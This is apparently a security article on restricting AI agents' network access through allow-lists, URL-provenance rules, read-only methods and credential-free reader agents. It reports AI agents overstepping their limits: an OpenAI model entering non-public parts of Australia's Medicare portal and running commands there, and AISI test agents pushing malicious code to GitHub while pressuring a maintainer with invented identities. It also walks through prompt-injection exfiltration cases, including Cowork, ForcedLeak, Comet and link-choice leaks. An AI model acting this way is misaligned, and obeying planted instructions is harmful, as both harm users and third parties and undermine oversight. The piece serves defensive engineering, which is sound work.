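Anthropic's Claude Cowork, an assistant that works on files in a folder on the user's computer, could be made to send those files to an attacker through an approved domain. Willison (2026), in *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, credits the company PromptArmor with the discovery. Cowork allowed outgoing requests only to listed domains, including `api.anthropic.com`, which it needs to work. In the attack, a malicious file in the user's folder contained instructions and a key to the attacker's own Anthropic account. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded other files from the folder to that account.

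The egress proxy let the upload through because the host was on the list. Both the proxy and the API worked as designed. SecurityWeek's *Claude AI APIs Can Be Abused for Data Exfiltration* describes a similar attack by the researcher Johann Rehberger on the environment where Claude runs code, so the problem wasn't specific to Cowork.

Anthropic concluded that an allow-list entry is better understood as a "capability grant" than as a filter on destinations. The entry for `api.anthropic.com` had allowed file uploads to any Anthropic account. Anthropic's fix is an additional proxy that lets a request through only if it carries the session token issued to that copy of Cowork, so it rejects the attacker's key. The proxy also blocks headers that would make Anthropic's servers fetch something on the caller's behalf.

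Anthropic put this proxy inside the virtual machine where Claude's code runs, because its servers can't distinguish Cowork's requests from any other customer's. However, a program that gained full control of the virtual machine could presumably bypass the proxy. Enforcing the account limit outside the sandbox is safer where possible. A proxy that already injects credentials can remove any key in the agent's request and add the company's own, so that uploads go only to the company's account.

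For any entry that names a code host, a file-storage service or an online form, an operator should find out whether outsiders can open accounts on the service and whether the agent could write to those accounts. If both are possible, the rule needs to specify the account as well as the host. GitLab's permanent entry for `gitlab.com` and its subdomains doesn't distinguish a customer's own projects from a stranger's.

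### Domains whose registration has lapsed

An entry can also become dangerous without any change to the list. Salesforce had allowed the domain `my-salesforce-cms.com` in the content security policy that covered its Agentforce assistants. The domain's registration expired, but the entry remained. According to BeyondMachines, researchers bought the domain for five dollars.

The researchers, from Noma Security, named the flaw ForcedLeak. An attacker could put instructions in a web form that potential customers use to send a company their details. When an employee later asked Agentforce to process the submission, the assistant could place customer data in an image address on the lapsed domain. The policy still permitted the domain, so the data would go to its new owner. Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical Vulnerability in Salesforce AgentForce Exposed* gives the flaw a severity of 9.4 out of 10.

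None of the checks on where a URL leads would have stopped this. The new owner can point the domain at an ordinary public address and get a valid certificate for it, and the host name in the request still matches the allow-list entry exactly.

Noma reported the problem on 28 July 2025, and Salesforce introduced a fix on 8 September, according to ThaiCERT's *ForcedLeak Vulnerability in Salesforce Agentforce Risks CRM Data Exposure via Prompt Injection*. Salesforce took back the domain and, as The Hacker News (2025) reports, began to enforce a list of trusted URLs on the assistants' output. This second allow-list is a reasonable part of the repair, since it covers addresses that the assistant produces, but it needs the same upkeep as the one that failed. OECD's *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks in Microsoft and Salesforce AI Agents* (2026) records further leaks from Agentforce after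 this fix, as well as leaks from Microsoft's Copilot Studio.

An operator can catch many lapsed domains with a daily program that looks up the registration of every listed domain, warns the entry's owner a few months before it expires, and suspends the entry if the registration ends or changes hands. A company can also host its own services on subdomains of its main domain instead of registering separate domains like the one Salesforce lost. If the shop hosts its images at `images.shop.example`, it controls that name for as long as it keeps `shop.example`. It must still delete the DNS record when it closes the image service, because on some hosting platforms another customer could claim the abandoned name.

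### Why the list is still worth keeping

An approved package proxy can lead to the internet, and an approved API can deliver files to a stranger. Allow-lists may therefore seem pointless, since an attacker could apparently just use one of these routes instead.

An allow-list still leaves the attacker far fewer routes. Without one, an attacker can collect data on any web server, set up in a few minutes. With one, the attacker has to find a flaw, an open account or an expired domain name among the listed services. The shop can check five services for these problems, but it can't check every server on the internet. The benefit depends on the quality of the entries, since a single neglected one let data out of Agentforce for five dollars.

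The list also works when both the model and the user have been deceived. In an internal exercise in February 2026, Anthropic's testers persuaded an employee to give Claude a prompt disguised as routine set-up instructions. One step told Claude to read the employee's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address, which Claude did in 24 of 25 runs. A list of approved hosts would have blocked those requests. Anthropic's model-level defences look for actions that depart from the user's wishes, but here the user had entered the instruction. Anthropic concludes that the dependable protection is to keep the credentials out of the agent's reach and to block the outgoing request, whatever the reason for it.

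Narrower rules then reduce what an attacker can do with each approved service. The shop's agents might use the following three.

| Approved service | What the host name alone permits | Narrower rule | What an attacker could still try |
|---|---|---|---|
| Package proxy | Every route on it | GET requests for package files | Exploiting a flaw in the download code |
| Shared code host | Uploads to any customer's account | The shop's own token and one private repository | Adding harmful code to that repository |
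| Courier's tracking site | Any path and query | The tracking path with a valid parcel number | Looking up other people's parcels |

A rule that permits only GET requests doesn't by itself stop an agent from leaking data, because the agent can put a secret in the URL's path or query, as Copilot did in EchoLeak. A secret sent to the courier's site this way would normally end up in the site's logs, where the attacker probably can't read it. The fixed path and the parcel-number check also leave little room in the URL for a secret.

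The shop should start with the code host, the only one of the three where a stranger can open an account and collect whatever the agent uploads. The package proxy comes next because it connects out to so many other machines.

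## Autonomous agents that need the open web

The shop can list its package proxy, code host and courier because it knows in advance what its agents need. Other agents need websites that nobody can list until the work has started.

Suppose the shop sets up two new agents. One corrects postal addresses in the customer database. It needs only the database's API at `customers.shop.example` and the post office's address checker at `addresses.post.example`, so a list of two domains is enough, and the shop can restrict the agent further by allowing only named operations. The other agent finds out what packaging rules and fees apply in the countries where the shop wants to sell. The answers may be on the sites of ministries, registers, trade associations or law firms, in a dozen languages, and the shop can't list the useful pages in advance because finding them is most of the agent's job.

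The research agent also works with little supervision. If it answers twelve questions a night and opens 40 pages for each, it makes 480 requests before anyone arrives in the morning. When a page is missing or a site blocks it, the agent chooses what to try next, and the operator may not have foreseen that choice.

### The Australian Medicare portal

In June 2026 an experimental OpenAI model was researching government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in the Australian state of Victoria. According to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), the model was supposed to use published statistics but found a way into non-public parts of the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a portal for data on the national health insurance system. It ran commands there, retrieved internal files and wrote files of its own. OpenAI has found no evidence that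 the model reached anyone's medical records. The model was for internal use only and lacked some of the safeguards in OpenAI's public products.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), a timeline based on documents tabled in parliament, dates the access to between 4 and 5 a.m. on 19 June, Australian time. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* gives 18 June, presumably because it was still the 18th in the United States. The agent had already tried and failed to get non-public data from another Australian health agency.

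OpenAI wrote in an email to the Australian government on 10 September that it had found no evidence of access to credentials, but its later statement, *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), includes credentials among the things the model retrieved. In that statement, OpenAI also apologised for its handling of the response.

A list of approved domains would probably not have prevented this. The portal publishes Medicare statistics, so anyone preparing a list for the question would have had good reason to include it. The agent sent its instructions through the portal's public reporting interface, which required no account or password.

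The case also shows that reviewing requests afterwards can be slow and expensive. OpenAI recorded the incident internally by 12 August, almost two months after it happened. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that OpenAI was spending more than US$500,000 a day to search about 50 petabytes of data for similar incidents and had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed that the Medicare breach might have gone undiscovered if the company had not emailed the agency.

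### The UK institute's 122 runs

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, had a different problem in July 2026, when agents in one of its evaluations took unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations on the internet. The agents were trying to solve a cybersecurity challenge on a simulated network. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, they took 19 such actions across 10 of the 122 runs, which used seven models.

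In the most serious case, an agent proposed a change containing malicious code to a public software project on GitHub, and used invented identities to press a maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no resulting real-world harm.

The agents reached the internet through access that AISI had deliberately given them so that they could download tools, not by breaking out of their sandbox. AISI had also switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. Its security team noticed the activity when data left a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from.

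Ten runs in 122 is about 8%, but this is a poor estimate of how often other agents would misbehave. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, most of them in a single line of activity. The runs also influenced one another, because one agent left accounts and messages on GitHub that later agents found and used. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe it could not solve the challenge within the intended scope. AISI doesn't think this fully explains the behaviour, since some agents went out of scope even when they had the instructions they needed.

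An allow-list would have helped more here than in the Medicare case. A list of sites for downloading tools would have excluded Tor and the file-transfer service that the agent used to send files to strangers. GitHub is harder to exclude because it hosts so many security tools. A rule that specifies only the host lets an agent submit code as well as download it. AISI now requires a justification for internet access instead of granting it by default, and is adding the detailed network controls it already used in its other evaluations.

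### A list for each task

An operator who can't write one list for all research may still be able to write one for a particular question. For a question about packaging rules in Germany, the list might contain the environment ministry, the national packaging register and the European Union's law site.

Anthropic's *Web fetch tool*, the documentation for a tool Claude uses to read web pages, describes an `allowed_domains` setting that the application can send with each request, so the list can change from one question to the next. According to an earlier edition of the page, an entry for a domain also covers its subdomains, and an entry can name a path, which is useful on shared hosts.

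A model can propose which domains to allow, but it should do so using only the user's question, before it reads any web page. The software should then lock the list so that instructions planted in a page can't add to it.

A per-task allow-list keeps the agent away from most of the internet, including most places where an attacker could collect data. But research often turns up sources nobody expected, and the agent can't open them. The German register, for example, might refer to a guide on a consultancy's site that isn't on the list. The agent can report the missing source at the end, and someone can rerun the question with a longer list, but that loses much of the benefit of leaving the agent to work overnight.

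### Only URLs from the user or a search tool

Another approach allows any domain but restricts where URLs can come from. Anthropic's fetch tool opens only URLs that have already appeared in the conversation, whether in the user's messages, the results of earlier searches and fetches, or the output of tools that run in the developer's own application. Claude can't open a URL it constructed itself, so an attacker can't simply tell it to leak a secret by adding it to a URL.

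When the tool appeared, Willison (2025) hoped for a stricter rule that accepted only URLs from the user's own prompts. The difference matters because the conversation may contain text from strangers. If a tool in the shop's application returns a customer's email, a URL in that email counts as having appeared in the conversation, and the rule does not check whether the sender is trustworthy.

Willison (2026) describes how Ayush Paul exploited a weakness in Claude's fetch tool. The tool accepted links from pages it had already fetched, so an attacker's page could supply the next set of permitted URLs. Claude could not change these URLs, but its choice of which to open revealed information. Paul used this to obtain the user's name, home city and employer.

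A choice between 32 links can reveal up to five bits of information. Ten such choices can reveal up to 50 bits, which is enough for a short name but not for a document. Capping the number of fetches therefore limits the leak. Anthropic's tool has a `max_uses` setting for this, but it sets no limit by default.

According to Willison, Anthropic has since closed the gap by stopping the tool from following links it finds in fetched pages. The June 2026 developer documentation, which predates his report, still listed such links as permitted, so developers should test what their version accepts.

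The repair makes the tool safer but less useful for research. An agent that reads a ministry's overview page can no longer open a regulation linked from that page unless a search also returns the regulation. The rule also prevents the agent from querying a statistics site, because that usually means writing a new URL. The question about medicine spending in Victoria may have needed such a query.

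An operator who builds the same rule into a tool on their own server still needs the address check, because a search result or an email can contain an internal address.

### Only pages already known to be public

OpenAI restricts which URLs an agent can open automatically, based on whether they were public before the conversation. *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (OpenAI, 2026) describes an independent index of the web, built by a crawler with no access to users' conversations or accounts. An agent may open a URL automatically if that exact URL is in the index. If a page tells the agent to add a user's email address to a URL, the new URL almost certainly won't be in the index.

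OpenAI gives two reasons for not relying on a list of trusted sites. Redirects can lead from a trusted site to an attacker's, and a strict list causes so many warnings that people learn to click through them. With the index, the agent can open an obscure page on a site that no list would include.

If a URL isn't in the index, OpenAI's software either tells the agent to try another site or warns the user. For an agent that works at night, telling it to try another site is the only practical option. According to OpenAI's *Designing agents to resist prompt injection*, the same mechanism covers page visits in its Atlas browser and both searches and page visits in its Deep Research tool. Covering searches makes sense, because a search query can carry private information as easily as a URL can.

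The index will lack very new pages and pages that a site creates for a single visitor. Some websites also ask OpenAI not to catalogue them. According to an OpenAI help page, ChatGPT asks the user to confirm every link to those sites. Few operators could maintain an index of their own, so most would depend on a provider for this rule.

OpenAI claims only that the check prevents an agent from quietly leaking a user's data through the URL itself. An indexed page can still contain false information or a prompt injection. An attacker could also publish several pages, wait for the crawler to index them, and try to learn something from which ones an agent opens. That would take more preparation than Paul's attack, and a limit on requests would again reduce the leak.

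### Read-only methods

A research agent mostly needs to read, so the operator can permit GET requests to any public site and block methods that submit data. Docker divides its agent tools roughly this way. Its fetch tool retrieves pages, and developers must add a separate API tool to use other HTTP methods.

This rule would stop an agent from registering an account on most websites, posting a comment or proposing a code change. It hinders a research agent less than most restrictions do, because the agent can still read most of the public web. It blocks some legitimate reading, since certain sites and APIs require searches to be sent as POST requests. Downloading a code repository with Git over `https` normally uses POST too, although many hosts also offer the files as an archive that a GET request can fetch.

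An agent that only reads can still obtain information it shouldn't. TechRadar's *OpenAI’s AI accessed government files, and its disclosure email was weirdly cheerful* reports another Australian case, in which an OpenAI model researching wildfire statistics sent specially written queries to a fire-history service and inferred details of the underlying database that the service was not meant to expose. The report doesn't suggest that the model changed any data. A method rule can't distinguish an ordinary query from one that exploits a weakness, but a rule against URLs written by the model could have blocked these queries if they were part of the URL.

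### A reader without credentials or internal routes

The operator can also accept that a web page may deceive the agent and limit the harm this could cause. Anthropic advises using its fetch tool only in trusted environments or with data that isn't sensitive. The shop can follow this advice by splitting the research agent in two.

The reader opens web pages. It runs on a network with no route to internal services or the metadata endpoint, and it has no passwords, customer data or memory of earlier work. The writer can use the shop's files but can't open web pages. For each country, the reader fills in a form with fixed fields:

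- whether the shop must register;
- the annual fee;
- the date from which the rule applies;
- the URL of the source.

Software checks the form before the writer receives it. The fee must be a number and the date must be a date, which leaves little room for a planted instruction. A free-text field would let one through. The writer should treat the source URL as text to print in its report, and the application should not automatically load anything from that URL.

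If a page takes over the reader, it can give the shop a wrong fee or reveal the question the shop asked. It can't take the customer database, because the reader never had access to it. The question may be sensitive, for example if it concerns a country that the shop has not yet announced.

This design has greater drawbacks when a task must combine private and public information. An agent that compares supplier contracts with market prices has to send the reader a product description without the contract. Some tasks are hard to split this way, and a form can leave out a qualification from the original page.

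### The rules applied to the two incidents

The table covers the commands sent to the Medicare portal and the malicious code submitted on GitHub. The rule is assumed to apply to every request the agent can make, including those from scripts it writes.

| Rule | Commands to the Medicare portal | Malicious code on GitHub |
|---|---|---|
| A list for each task | Permitted, if the list includes the portal | Permitted, if the list includes GitHub |
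| Only URLs from the user or a search tool | Probably refused, because the model wrote the requests | Refused, because the tool only retrieves pages |
| Only pages known to be public | Probably refused, for the same reason | Refused, for the same reason |
| Read-only methods | Refused only if the commands needed a method other than GET | Refused |
| A reader without credentials or internal routes | Permitted, because the portal required no login | Permitted, because the agent could open its own account |

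As the bottom row shows, separating the reader from the shop's secrets protects the shop but not the strangers whose websites the reader visits. The restrictions on URLs and methods protect those strangers as well.

For the packaging research, the shop could use a separate reader that sends only GET requests, opens only URLs returned by a search tool, and stops after a fixed number of pages. If the research often needs a particular statistics portal, the developers can add a named operation that builds a valid query for it. AISI's agents could not have done their work under these rules, because a security test has to send unusual requests. AISI could still apply the rules to the real internet and leave the simulated network unrestricted.

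### Narrow and general browser agents

A browser agent clicks buttons and fills in forms as well as reading pages, so its mistakes can do more harm. *Building Browser Agents* (Vardanyan, 2025) argues that developers should build specialised browser agents whose limits are set in code, and calls general-purpose autonomous operation "fundamentally unsafe". Vardanyan founded FillApp, the company whose browser agent the paper describes, so he has a commercial interest in the conclusion.

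Vardanyan argues that even a 1% rate of successful attacks is too high for a browser agent, because the agent often works in the user's own browser, where the user is already logged in to email, banking and company systems. He cites a demonstration by the browser company Brave against Comet, Perplexity's AI browser. Hidden text on a page made Comet fetch one-time passwords from the user's email when the user had asked only for a summary.

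Newer models such as Claude Opus 5 resist these attacks better than the models of 2025, but an agent that opens hundreds of pages a night gives an attacker many chances. An agent that only corrects addresses doesn't need to open a bank's website, so the developer can block that site.

The case for general agents is that a specialised agent can't handle questions its developer never thought of, and that somebody has to build and maintain one for each kind of work. OpenAI also points out that people visit far more sites than the most popular few. General agents can be capable, too. Vardanyan reports a claimed success rate of 89.1% on 586 tasks in the WebVoyager benchmark for Browser Use, an open-source framework for browser agents.

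Vardanyan's own agent completed about 85% of the 53 challenges in the WebGames benchmark, compared with about 50% for earlier browser agents and 95.7% for people. He attributes this result to how the agent represents pages, its browser tools and its prompts. The result supports those engineering choices, but it isn't evidence that narrow agents complete more work or are safer.

Much of the disagreement disappears if the developer considers reading and acting separately. Vardanyan's objection is strongest against an agent that can visit any site with all of its user's logins. The shop's reader can visit almost any public site but has no logins, while the address agent can change customer records but can contact only two domains. A general agent that must both browse freely and act on a user's accounts remains hard to secure. If an assistant compares flights on unfamiliar sites and then pays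 for one, for example, at least the payment should be a separate, narrowly defined operation.

### Measuring what a strict rule costs

An operator needs to know how many tasks fail because of a rule. OpenAI's post on links gives no figure for how often its check stops a useful request, and Anthropic's documentation gives none for how many tasks fail under a domain list. The WebGames scores compare different agents, so they can't show how the same agent performs with and without a list.

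The shop can measure this itself by running 100 past research questions, whose answers the staff have checked, twice each with the same model. One run would use the proposed rule, and the other would use a reader that may open any public page with GET requests. Neither would have credentials or internal routes. If the agent answers 84 questions correctly with the wider access and 75 under the rule, the shop should repeat the test before attributing the whole difference to the rule, because model answers vary from run to run.

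The questions that fail only under the allow-list are more informative than the totals. If most of them needed the same three sites, the shop can review those sites and add them. If each needed a different site, a longer list won't help much, and a rule about where URLs come from is a better choice.

The test should also include some questions that the agent can't answer under the rule. AISI sees good reason to think that nearly impossible tasks make models more likely to go out of bounds, and a strict rule makes some ordinary tasks impossible. The agent's instructions should accept "not found" as an answer, and the testers should read the log of refused requests for these questions. One refused request followed by "not found" is a good result, but an agent that makes a long run of attempts to get round the rule isn't ready to work unattended.
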